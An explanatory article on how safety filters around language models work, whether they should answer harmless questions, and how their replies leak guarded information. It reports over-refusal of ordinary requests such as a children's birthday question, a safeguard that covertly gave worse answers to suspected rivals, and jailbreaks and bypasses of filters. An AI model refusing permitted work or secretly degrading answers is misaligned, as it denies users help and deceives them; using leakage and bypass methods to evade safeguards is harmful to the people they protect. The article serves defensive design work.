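# Whether safety filters for language models should answer benign questions, and how filter answers leak

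## What is a safety filter, and what can it say back?

A safety filter checks what a user sends to a language model, what the model writes back, or both, and returns a verdict on each piece of text, such as allow or block. The filter is separate from the main model, which is the language model that answers the user. Companies place filters around chatbots, coding agents and customer-service assistants to prevent help with weapons or hacking, catch abusive text and keep confidential data from getting out.

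Most of the text that reaches a filter is harmless, but some of it still looks suspicious. Designers have to choose whether the filter lets such a request through, refuses it with or without a reason, passes it to another model, or answers it. Their choice affects what the person gets and can also reveal something about the filter's rules or the information behind them.

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy runs an assistant on its website that must not reveal an unannounced recall of product 417, one of the pharmacy's 1,000 products. A customer asks whether it is safe to take product 417 with milk. The question and its true answer are both harmless, but the question names the one product the filter guards, and anything odd about the reply could be a clue to the recall.

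### Filters and trained refusals

A main model can also decline a request itself, because its developers trained it to. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, distinguishes training methods, which shape the model before anyone uses it, from filters, which work when the user asks. Developers use both because training alone has not been enough. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write that they build filters at Google DeepMind because current training does not make refusals robust enough against people who set out to misuse a model. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trains that model's refusals on biological topics separately from its filters, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same prompts.

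A refusal from the filter and one from the main model can look identical to the person typing. Programmers who build on a model can tell them apart more easily. According to *Handle streaming refusals*, Anthropic's guide for its Claude models, a refusal the model writes arrives as ordinary text, while a filter's refusal carries a machine-readable stop signal. Someone testing a finished chatbot from outside may not have such a signal, so the term over-refusal means declining harmless requests, whether the filter or the main model does it.

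### Before, after or during the reply

An input filter checks the request before the main model processes it. Blocking a request at this point saves the computation needed to generate an answer. An output filter checks the reply, so it can catch harmful answers to innocent-looking requests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. This can delay the reply because the system may have to hold text back until the check is done.

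In the pharmacy example, it matters a lot whether the filter checks the request or the reply. An input filter has only the request, which names product 417. An output filter has the drafted reply, here a sentence about milk, and should fire only if that draft mentions the recall.

In a third arrangement, the filter reads the reply as the main model writes it and can cut it off partway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) paired this kind of output filter with an input filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's successor, which reads each stretch of the reply together with the request, because some replies look harmless on their own. Anthropic invited testers to break the filters, and they found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the newer one. The newer design's rate was about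 half the older one's, though that ratio is imprecise because it rests on a count of only two. The newer design also cost about 50% more to run.

OpenAI says that in higher-risk uses of GPT-6 Astra, a fast check can pause a reply as it is being sent to the user. During the pause, a separate check decides whether the content is harmful, and the reply then either resumes or ends there.

Filters may also read more than the user's message. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for users of Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, lists memory, files, web search results and content from connected services among the things its checks review. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger a filter. If the pharmacy's assistant looked up product 417 in an internal stock file, and the file mentioned the recall, a question about milk could trigger the filter.

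### Four kinds of filter

The simplest filter is a word list, which checks text for forbidden terms. It costs almost nothing, and its owner can always see why it fired. But it matches words regardless of meaning. A list containing "recall" would block a customer who can't recall whether they took this morning's tablet, and would miss one who asks if the company is withdrawing a product. The test set XSTest targets this kind of confusion. According to Artificial Analysis, 250 of its 450 prompts are safe but contain words that often appear in unsafe requests.

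A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead. It scores how likely each text is to belong to a category, such as threats, and the operator sets the threshold above which the filter flags a text. The classifier also picks up faults in its examples. BlueDot cites a finding that Perspective, a classifier of online comments, was significantly more likely to label a text toxic if it was in German.

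A guard model is a language model trained or prompted to label content as allowed or not. Some guard models return only "safe" or "unsafe". Others add a code from a fixed list of harms, or judge the text against a written policy from the operator. Under Artificial Analysis' definition, a guard model does not chat or answer questions, though some are able to. For comparison, the firm also took two general-purpose language models, which can answer questions, and turned them into filters with a short instruction to return only a label.

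The last kind, the probe, does not read text at all. While a language model processes words it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. In the simplest version that Kramár and colleagues describe, the score of a text with *n* tokens (words or pieces of words) is

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

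where $x_j$ holds the activations for token *j* and $w$ is a set of weights learned from labelled examples. The filter fires if the score, after conversion to a number between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold. Because the main model computes the activations anyway, the only extra cost is this sum. In tests on cyber-attack requests their best probes performed comparably to large language models used as filters, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

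The averaging in that formula is a weakness because a short harmful passage in a long document barely changes the mean. Kramár and colleagues therefore built probes that use the highest-scoring token or short stretch instead. But a single stray token can then trigger a false positive, which Cunningham and colleagues guard against by averaging over a sliding window during training. Probes can also still fail when real traffic differs from their training examples.

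Any such filter makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless request or reply that the filter flags, like the question about milk. A false negative is a harmful one that it lets through, such as a reply that mentions the recall. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* warns that the company's filters may make both. Lowering the threshold for flagging reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and some operators do this on purpose. Anthropic's post on the cybersecurity safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5 uses the term "safety margin" for probably harmless requests that the company blocks anyway so that fewer harmful ones get through. A request then has to look very clearly safe to pass.

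### A cheap check first, a slower one second

Running a capable guard model on every message takes a lot of compute, and a lighter filter alone makes too many mistakes, so many systems now combine the two. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the version the company uses against harmful hacking. A probe on the model's activations screens all traffic. When the probe flags an exchange, a second model trained for the purpose checks it, and the combined outputs of the probe and the second model determine whether to block.

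The gain comes from the different effects of a false positive at each step. If the probe wrongly flags an exchange, the second check can still clear it, so the mistake only uses a little computing time. The user loses an answer only if the second check is also wrong. The first check can therefore flag exchanges readily. In an earlier two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, about 10% of traffic went on to the second check. The first check was a small language model that used about a third as much compute as the second, so the pair used roughly 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second check on all traffic. Replacing the small model with a probe removes most of the 0.33.

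Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Text that scores below the lower one passes, text that scores above the higher one is treated as an attack, and only text in between goes to a language model. With about 8% of cases in that middle band, the combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the error bars are wide. OpenAI divides the work differently. It first checks only whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, then uses a second check to decide whether the reply is dangerous.

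That last division would suit the pharmacy. A quick check flags product 417, a slower one processes the exchange and identifies a question about milk, and the customer gets an answer after a delay too short to notice. A system with only the quick check has to decide immediately how to respond to the customer.

### What a filter can do after its verdict

The table lists the main options, each with a possible reply from the pharmacy's assistant. In this example, milk is in fact safe with product 417.

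| Action | What the user sees | Reply to the question about milk |
|---|---|---|
| Pass silently | The main model's answer, with no sign of a check | "Yes, you can take it with milk." |
| Block with a fixed message | The same short refusal every time | "Sorry, I can't help with that." |
| Name a category | A refusal with a label | "Declined: restricted product information." |
| Explain | A refusal with a reason | "I can't discuss this product until a notice about it is public." |
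| Rewrite | An edited answer, marked as such | "Yes, you can take it with milk. (We cut part of this reply.)" |
| Answer the question itself | An answer that the filter wrote | "Yes, milk is fine." |
| Fall back to another model | An answer from a different, usually less capable, model, often with a notice | "Our basic assistant took this question. Yes, milk is fine." |
| Intervene silently | An ordinary-looking answer that the filter has changed | "It is best to ask a pharmacist about food and drink." |

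Commercial systems mix these. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a filter blocks a request from a program built on Claude, the program receives a refusal signal, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio" and a one-sentence explanation. The sample explanation, that the request "could enable cyber harm", adds little to the category. The program's developer decides how much of this the end user sees.

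In Anthropic's own apps, a less capable Claude model often answers flagged requests to Opus 5 or 5.5, and the user sees a notice and a label with that model's name. Users can switch off this fallback, in which case the conversation pauses and they can edit the message or send it to the other model themselves. Anthropic says it blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, with no fallback. OpenAI leaves switching models to the user. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) mentions an option to retry a prompt on a lower-capability model. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI warned that extra checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work.

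A filter that stops a reply partway through leaves a fragment. Anthropic tells developers to discard the fragment unless they have set up a fallback for a streamed reply, in which case a second model can continue from it. A fragment can reveal that something was withheld. For example, a customer who reads "Yes, you can take it with milk, but you should know that" and then nothing else can tell that more was coming.

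Publicly known cases of silent intervention are rarer. LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* describes a safeguard in Claude Fable 5 that gave worse answers to users suspected of building rival models, without telling them. Anthropic later replaced the safeguard with a fallback to an Opus model.

The pharmacy's replies differ in how much they leak as well as in how helpful they are. Protected information is whatever the system is meant to withhold, such as secret rules, confidential data or dangerous knowledge. Leakage is what an observer can infer about that information from the system's replies, even if no reply states it. The explanation in the table gives the recall away almost outright. The fixed message doesn't mention a recall, but a customer who asks the same question about all 1,000 products will get 999 answers and one refusal. If that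 customer has heard that some product is about to be recalled, the probability that it is number 417 rises from one in a thousand to nearly one. Fallback with a notice leaks no less than the fixed message, because the customer learns both that milk is fine and that 417 is the only product the usual assistant would not discuss.

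## Should the filter answer a harmless question itself or pass it on?

A filter built from a language model could answer the question about milk instead of labelling it. An early public design already had its filter write more than a verdict. In a December 2022 post for Aligned AI, *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking*, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman proposed that a second language model, the prompt evaluator, check each prompt before ChatGPT received it. They tried this with ChatGPT in both roles. Their instructions told the evaluator to play Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, and said that malicious hackers had written some of the prompts. The evaluator had to say yes or no to letting the prompt through, then explain its thinking step by step. The prompt would go to ChatGPT if the evaluator said yes; otherwise the user would get an error message.

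The user would never see the explanation, and it could not improve the verdict either. A language model writes its reply one piece at a time. Commenters on the post pointed out that an evaluator that starts with "no" has therefore given its verdict before any reasoning, and the rest of its reply can only justify it. Armstrong and Gorman agreed that putting the reasoning before the verdict was better.

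The evaluator's designers gave 95% odds that someone would break their exact approach within a week, and commenters did find prompts that got through. The evaluator also rejected many harmless requests, including all four that one commenter tried, among them a story about Cookie Monster and ideas for a ten-year-old's birthday. Another commenter called it "way too paranoid to be practical". A commenter also tested a version that replaced the Yudkowsky persona with "an AI researcher" and no longer asked for an explanation. It still rejected the malicious examples but passed a handful of harmless ones. Changing the persona alone had not helped, which suggests that dropping the explanation made the difference, though the trials were few.

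The successor to this evaluator was much less suspicious. Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, put the reasoning first and the verdict last, and ran the evaluator several times on each prompt. Each "yes, this is dangerous" scores +2 and each "no" scores −1, and a positive total blocks the prompt. With *y* yes-votes out of *N*, the total is

$$2y - (N - y) = 3y - N$$

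so the filter blocks when more than a third of the votes are yes. With five votes, two are enough. The researchers tried it on 250 ordinary prompts. A version using Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked none of them, and one using the much smaller Llama 3 8B blocked one, a question about meeting women. Both blocked over 98% of the prompts in each of five harmful sets. Ordinary prompts are an easy test, and no blocks in 250 is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%. But the result does suggest that the 2022 complaint was about one set of instructions, and that a prompted evaluator need not be so suspicious.

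### Reasons to let the filter only label

The right answer to a harmless question often depends on things the filter doesn't have, which may include the earlier conversation, the operator's instructions about what the assistant is for, and the main model's tools, such as a product database. If a customer asks about product 417 and then types "and with coffee?", a model needs to have read both messages to answer. An operator could give the filter all of this, but would then be running a second main model.

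A filter that doesn't have the operator's instructions can cause problems even when it only refuses. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a creative-writing assistant behind a guard model tuned to refuse as much as possible. The guard model turns down requests that the operator's rules allow. If it also wrote answers, it would write them without those rules.

Filters also tend to be small, because they have to run on every message. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) covers ten open guard models with between one and nine billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. A model of that size can be large enough to recognise a threat, but it stores far fewer facts than a leading chatbot.

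Users would also get less consistent replies if two models answered. Even one model's replies can vary with the wording of a request. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on dual-use requests, which could serve a good or a bad purpose, and worded each request five ways. In 25% of the sets of five, some wordings got a safe reply and others an unsafe one. If the wording also decided which of two models replied, that would add another source of variation, and users wouldn't know why the advice had changed.

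The remaining reason is security. A paragraph from the filter can carry much more information than a two-valued verdict, which carries at most one bit, and it can reveal parts of the policy that the filter works from. A user who sees how the filter words its replies can also adjust the next message to steer the filter's response.

A model may also be easier to fool when it answers than when it judges. Armstrong and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts that had drawn harmful replies from Llama 3 8B as an assistant. When the same model acted as an evaluator, it blocked 99.8% of them. This somewhat overstates the evaluator's advantage, because the researchers had picked prompts that fooled the assistant. Still, a filter that both judges and answers is probably easier to attack through its answers.

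### A labelling model tested as a chatbot

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) includes a rare direct test of how models trained to label text perform as chatbots. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, label text against the operator's written policy. OpenAI made them by further training its general-purpose gpt-oss models. It advises against using them as chatbots, but tested that use because anyone can download them and do so. The table compares each labelling model with the gpt-oss model it was made from. Higher is better in every row.

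| Test | Ordinary 120b | Labelling 120b | Ordinary 20b | Labelling 20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels text correctly under several policies at once | 0.325 | 0.463 | 0.321 | 0.436 |
| Resists instructions injected by the user | 0.780 | 0.728 | 0.639 | 0.512 |
| Withholds a phrase the developer has forbidden | 0.909 | 0.789 | 0.661 | 0.439 |
| Withholds a password the developer has set | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.946 | 0.921 |
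| Keeps its system prompt from being extracted | 0.832 | 0.993 | 0.881 | 0.867 |
| Avoids unsafe replies to messages showing intent to self-harm | 0.950 | 0.864 | 0.893 | 0.835 |

The extra training made both models much better at labelling, as the first row shows, but mostly worse at following instructions in chat. When a user tried to trick the smaller labelling model into writing a phrase the developer had forbidden, it avoided writing it less than half the time. An exception was protecting the system prompt, the hidden text that sets a model up for its job, which the larger labelling model revealed in under 1% of attempts, compared with about 17% for the ordinary one. OpenAI says it does not know why the labelling models tend to do worse on these tests.

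The two models of each size share a starting point, so the extra training probably caused the large differences between them. OpenAI doesn't report error bars or the number of test prompts, so a gap as small as the one between 0.881 and 0.867 may be chance.

The test conditions also differed from those of a filter that answers harmless questions. The model worked alone as a chatbot, and most of the prompts were attempts to trick it. Nobody asked it to label a message and answer it in the same reply, or compared its answers to easy questions with those of a stronger main model. Still, the results give operators a reason not to assume that a model that labels messages well will also keep secrets well in conversation.

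Model size seems to affect factual accuracy more than the labelling training does. Without web access, the smaller labelling model answered 7% of a set of short factual questions correctly and 90% incorrectly. The ordinary model of the same size did about as badly. The larger labelling model answered 14% correctly. A filter of either size would need to look things up in a reliable source, rather than rely on memory, to answer questions about medicines.

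### When a filter answers by accident

A guard model can also answer a message by mistake. It is usually a chat model with extra training, and the text it has to label may itself be a question or an instruction. Sometimes the model responds to that text instead of labeling it. Commenters saw this in the 2022 evaluator when one message led it to stop acting as an evaluator and reply as somebody else.

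Young found the same fault in two of the ten guard models he tested. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B wrote a substantive reply instead of a verdict in 13.6% of its responses, and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did so in 11.1%. Some of the replies contained the harmful material that the models should have blocked. Young suggests that the training as a general assistant resurfaces when the later safety training is too weak. He counted these replies with an automatic search for long, conversational responses and checked only a sample by hand. Most of his test prompts were attacks, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary traffic.

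Other guard models produce stray text that doesn't answer the user's question. *ThinkGuard* (2025) shows one that added irrelevant political content to its assessments and another that repeated or contradicted its labels.

The usual remedy is a fixed output format. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) prints a typical instruction, which requires the first line to read "safe" or "unsafe" and a second line to list any categories violated. But the model can fail to follow such an instruction, as Young's two models did when told to classify. Software can enforce the format more strictly by letting the model produce only text that fits a template. The gpt-oss-safeguard models support such a feature, called Structured Outputs.

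A commenter on the 2022 post suggested having the model write nothing. Before a language model picks its first word, it assigns a probability to every word it might write. The system can compare the probability of "yes" with a threshold, so there is no reply to steer or leak. Ordinary classifiers and probes already produce scores instead of text, so they cannot have this problem either.

A strict format keeps the filter's text away from users, but the label can still be wrong. The system also needs a rule for replies that don't fit the format. Treating them as "allow" lets attackers benefit from confusing the filter, while treating them as "block" needlessly denies answers to harmless users. In some of Young's tests, 13 to 21% of Nemotron's outputs couldn't be read as verdicts, so this choice could affect many people. Armstrong and colleagues exclude such replies and take the vote from the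 remaining runs.

The format only has to limit what leaves the filter. Their evaluator reasons freely, and the system uses only the last word. Operators who want to know why the filter fired can keep the reasoning in a log. Some newer guard models write an explanation for this purpose, including Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard, one of 18 compared in *TRACE* (2026).

### Reasons to let the filter answer

The simplest argument for an answering filter is cost. If a small model has already read "What are your opening hours?", sending the question on to a large one looks wasteful. Suppose that the main model costs 1 unit per request, that a share *q* of requests are trivial, and that the filter can answer each of those for *a* units. Answering them in the filter then saves $q(1-a)$ per request on average. But a filter that can answer costs more to run than one that can only label. If the two cost $c_A$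 and $c_L$ per request, the operator saves money only when

$$q(1-a) > c_A - c_L$$

If a fifth of requests are trivial and the filter answers them at a twentieth of the main model's cost, the average saving per request is 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 of that cost. A small guard model that costs 0.05 would therefore save money overall, even compared with a probe that costs almost nothing, but one that reasons at length and costs 0.25 would not. OpenAI says that gpt-oss-safeguard can take too much time and computing to run easily on all of a platform's content, and it puts smaller classifiers in front of its own internal version.

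The formula also overstates the saving from letting the filter answer, because trivial requests probably cost less than average to run on the main model. An operator can get the same saving by sending easy questions to a small chat model that does no filtering and isn't given the filter's rules.

The argument that a filter should answer in emergencies is harder to dismiss. Someone who writes about wanting to die and gets "Sorry, I can't help with that" may not write again. One commenter on the 2022 post gave the evaluator a third verdict, "flag", which would send the conversation to a human operator if the user needed urgent help. The evaluator used it too often in the trial, but a filter can flag emergencies without writing the reply itself. A label such as "self-harm" can trigger a message that specialists wrote in advance, with the correct telephone number for the user's country. In OpenAI's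 tests, the labelling models gave unsafe replies to messages about self-harm more often than the ordinary models did, which is a reason to prefer a prepared message, or a main model trained for such conversations, to a reply from the filter.

A filter could also explain why it blocked a question. Someone who learns that the filter blocked their question for naming a restricted product can rephrase it or phone the shop. A short list of prepared reasons, one for each label, would provide most of this benefit. For a harmless question, even a well-worded explanation is a poor substitute for an answer.

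### Stricter answers for flagged requests only

Designers can also use the filter only to route requests. Those it labels safe go to the main model as usual. The rest go to a model trained to be more careful, or to the main model in a more careful mode. The harmless majority of requests therefore never reach the careful version, which tends to refuse too much. This differs from falling back to a weaker model, which is safer mainly because it can do less.

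*Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) tested the version with one model in two modes. The filter is a probe. At several layers of the main model, it compares the activations for the prompt's last token with the averages for known safe and known unsafe prompts, then combines these comparisons into a single probability that the prompt is unsafe. If the probe flags a prompt, the system either adds a safety reminder to the prompt or shifts the model's activations directly (activation steering).

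They measured how often harmful prompts got harmful replies and how often harmless prompts got refusals. For Llama 3 8B the results were:

| Treatment | Harmful replies to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 2.5% |
| Safety reminder on every prompt | 25.1% | 6.0% |
| Safety reminder on flagged prompts only | 26.9% | 4.0% |
| Activation steering on every prompt | 35.9% | 53.8% |
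| Activation steering on flagged prompts only | 44.6% | 4.7% |
| Plain refusal of flagged prompts | 15.5% | 5.9% |

Adding the reminder only to flagged prompts avoided a third of the wrongful refusals and reduced safety only slightly. Always-on activation steering made the model refuse more than half of all harmless prompts. Steering only on flagged prompts fixed that, but this model still did worse on both measures than with no treatment.

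A plain refusal was the safest choice, and it scored best on the researchers' combined measure for all four models they tried. The trade-off was sharper on Mistral 7B, where replacing the refusal with a reminder cut wrongful refusals from 6.2% to 2.4% but raised harmful replies from 16% to 55%. The design therefore depends heavily on how well the careful mode works. If it is weak, the filter correctly identifies dangerous requests but passes them to a model that answers them. However, the combined measure doesn't count how useful a reply is, so it leaves out the main advantage of answering.

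### A note to the main model

Huang and colleagues propose that the filter write advice for the main model instead of a reply to the user. Their guard model reads the request *x* and produces a label *c* and a short explanation *e*. If it sees a concern, the system puts both in front of the request,

$$\tilde{x} = [\text{Risk} = c;\ \text{Explanation} = e]\ \|\ x$$

where ‖ means that one text follows the other. The main model answers this longer prompt under its usual instructions. A false positive then costs the user some extra caution in the answer, and the answer still comes from the model with the conversation and the tools.

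The delay is small. The guard model took less than 5% of the main model's time. Flagged requests go through the main model a second time, so the total delay depends on how many requests are flagged. The total was 2 to 3% when one request in a thousand was harmful and 8 to 10% when one in ten was.

The guard model's notes helped on some harmless questions. Huang and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's answers with and without them. For requests with typos and other noise, the answers with notes won 63% of comparisons and lost 34%. For questions that call for honesty about what the model can't know or do, they won 69% and lost 28%. But notes written by GPT-4o, a more capable general model, made answers to noisy requests worse: those answers lost 59% of comparisons and won 39%. All these comparisons cover harmless requests. For sensitive ones, the researchers give only two worked examples, in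 which the main model answers within its rules where a blocking filter would have refused. That is not enough to show that a dangerous request stays unanswered when a note replaces the block.

### Safe completions

OpenAI trains the main model to make this judgement. Earlier models learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer in full or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that this decision can depend on how the request is worded. They asked OpenAI's model o3 for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnics in two wordings. It answered the neutral one in full and refused the one that sounded suspicious.

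Under the newer method, called safe completion, the model learns to give the most helpful answer that stays within policy. It first studies examples with three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer without practical detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In a second stage it practises, and each reply earns a reward

$$r = h \times s$$

where *h* is how helpful the reply is and *s* how safe, both between 0 and 1. Because the two are multiplied, a fully helpful but plainly unsafe reply earns 1 × 0 = 0. A flat refusal might earn 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a safe reply that offers a useful alternative 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. For a harmless question nothing limits *s*, so the best strategy is simply to answer well.

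The cleanest test compared two models that differed only in whether they were trained on safe completions. Yuan and colleagues took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and had each model answer every prompt four times. The model trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the rest, though it did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity. Its safe replies were slightly more helpful on harmless and dual-use requests. On malicious requests, they scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, mostly because the model offered warnings and alternatives where the other model only refused.

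Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, then compared the two models' replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the old model's. They found the new model's reply more helpful in 53% of pairs and the old model's more helpful in 30%.

GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, was also safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones, though the two models differ in many other ways. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

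In a less reassuring study from outside the company, Uppaal and colleagues sorted replies to dual-use requests by type and had another model grade them. General answers that stayed on the risky topic were unsafe 58% of the time, compared with 52% for direct answers. Replies that turned the request into a safer task and helped with that in detail were unsafe only 19% of the time. Models may give general answers mainly to the riskiest requests, so the style itself may not cause the higher rate. The grading model was also less reliable than a single human rater, with harm scores for dual-use replies that were off by an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.56 for the human.

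Even so, the result is a reason for caution about the middle one of OpenAI's three response types, because leaving out the practical steps doesn't reliably make an answer safe. GPT-5.4 had the best overall score of the 20 models for combining safety and help. When it gave an unsafe reply and was shown the request again, it could often classify a full answer as inappropriate. A separate output filter can catch some of these unsafe replies, and it only needs to output a label.

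### The question about milk

A label-only filter labels the customer's question about product 417 "safe" and passes it to the main model. That model looks up the leaflet, follows the pharmacy's instructions and replies, "Yes, you can take it with milk." If the customer then asks about coffee, the model still has the first question in its context. The weakness of this design is that the filter may wrongly label the question "unsafe" because it names 417, in which case the customer gets "Sorry, I can't help with that" and has to ask someone else.

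An answering filter would spare the customer that refusal. But its rules include the recall, which it must not reveal, and it may not have the leaflet it needs to answer correctly. If it wrote "Yes, milk is fine" from memory, it might be right, but the answer would be wrong for some antibiotics, which milk makes less effective. The question about coffee might then go to the main model, which may have no record of the first answer. The customer could also ask the filter why it had replied instead of the usual assistant, and its reply could reveal the recall. Even if it didn't, a change of style on this one product could be a clue, as ordinary answers sometimes are.

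Passing the question on is therefore the better default. The pharmacy can also reduce the effect of a wrong label by sending the main model a note instead of blocking the question. The note needs careful wording, because "Recall pending on 417" would reveal the secret to the model that talks to customers. "Answer only the question about food and drink" would get the customer an answer about milk without mentioning the recall.

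## How many harmless requests do filters stop, and at what cost?

Even when a filter is accurate, most of the requests it stops are harmless, because harmful requests are so rare. If 100 out of a million requests are harmful, a filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest will stop 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. Less than 2% of the requests it stops are harmful.

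Let *b* be the share of requests that are harmful (the base rate), *r* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it flags (the false-positive rate). The harmful share of everything it stops is then

$$\frac{br}{br + (1-b)f}$$

| Harmful requests per million | Share of them caught | False-positive rate | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Harmful share of all stopped |
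|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 0.5% | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.5% | 99 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 0.5% | 9,500 | 4,950 | 66% |

Catching 99% of harmful requests instead of 95% barely changes the share of stopped requests that are harmful. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth raises that share to only 16%. For half of the stopped requests to be harmful, the filter could flag only about one in 10,500 harmless requests. The share also depends heavily on the traffic. With the same filter, it would be far higher where one request in a hundred is harmful, as might happen on a service that attackers have singled out.

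A two-stage filter is one way to reduce the share of harmless requests wrongly flagged from 0.5% to 0.05%. If the first check passes 10% of harmless requests to the second, and the second wrongly flags 0.5% of those, the overall rate is 0.10 × 0.005 = 0.05%. In practice, the second check gets the harder cases, so its error rate on them is probably higher than 0.5%.

A filter can be worth using even if few of the requests it stops are harmful. In the first row, the filter stops about 53 harmless requests for each harmful one. That is a poor trade if the harm is a rude limerick, but a good one if the harm is a nerve agent and each of the 53 users loses a few minutes.

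### Thresholds and the safety margin

An operator can lower the threshold to catch more of the questions a filter should stop, but the filter will then block more harmless ones too. Raising it has the opposite effect. Suppose the pharmacy's filter gives "Is 417 being withdrawn?" a score of 0.9 and the question about milk 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 blocks only the question about withdrawal. A threshold of 0.2 blocks both, but would also catch a deliberately indirect question about the recall that scored 0.25.

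The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, $C_m$ the cost of letting a harmful request through and $C_b$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the cheaper choice when $p\,C_m > (1-p)\,C_b$, or

$$p > \frac{C_b}{C_b + C_m}$$

If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, the operator should block anything with more than about one chance in 10,000 of being harmful. The operator can therefore have reason to block a request it believes is almost certainly harmless. The calculation assumes that the two harms can be measured on one scale and that the filter's score is a true probability, and neither is easy to ensure. It also explains why fallback and strict filters go together. An answer from a weaker model is less bad for the user than a refusal, so $C_b$ falls and the threshold can fall with it.

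Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes such a policy. Anthropic's cybersecurity filters are meant to stop both clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones, such as those that could help either an attacker or a defender. The filters also have a safety margin beyond these requests, which Anthropic made much larger for Claude Fable 5 than at any earlier launch.

The margin allows for the filters' mistakes and limits the damage from jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks shift a filter's behaviour only a little, so an attacker who uses one may reach only material in the margin, which is unlikely to do damage.

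According to Anthropic, researchers at Amazon found a way in June 2026 to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government put export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone until July 1. When Anthropic ran the same tasks on older and weaker models, several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the demonstration. It concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work inside the margin. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it tested, including some from other companies.

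The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This weakens the case for a margin, which is useful because a breach of it does little harm. If the company responds to each breach by defending the margin too, it in effect adds a second margin, and more harmless requests get flagged.

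### Claude Fable's filters in 2026

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter filters. Anthropic said in its June 9 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, that Fable's filters triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Flagged requests went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. For the time being, most requests about biology or chemistry went to Opus 4.8, whatever their purpose.

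The 5% is easy to misread. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief called it a false-positive rate, but it includes correct flags, and it counts sessions instead of requests. If a filter flags each request with probability *f*, the chance of at least one flag in a session of *n* requests is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If a filter flags 0.05% of harmless requests, about 5% of sessions with 100 such requests will contain at least one flag. If it flags 0.5%, 39% of those sessions will. These figures are rough because, in practice, flags cluster in certain topics. Coding agents can send hundreds of requests for one task, which is why people who run them meet filters more often than people who ask a quick question.

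The classifier that Anthropic announced on June 30 stopped more harmless requests from programmers, though the company didn't say how many more. A later update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on August 7.

Anthropic began by rewriting the classifier's constitution, the written rules for what it should flag and allow. The company added detailed descriptions of harmless uses and asked experts inside and outside Anthropic to comment. It then retrained the classifier on new data made from the revised rules and checked that the classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now reach Fable far more often. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a fallback model, which is now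 Claude Opus 5.

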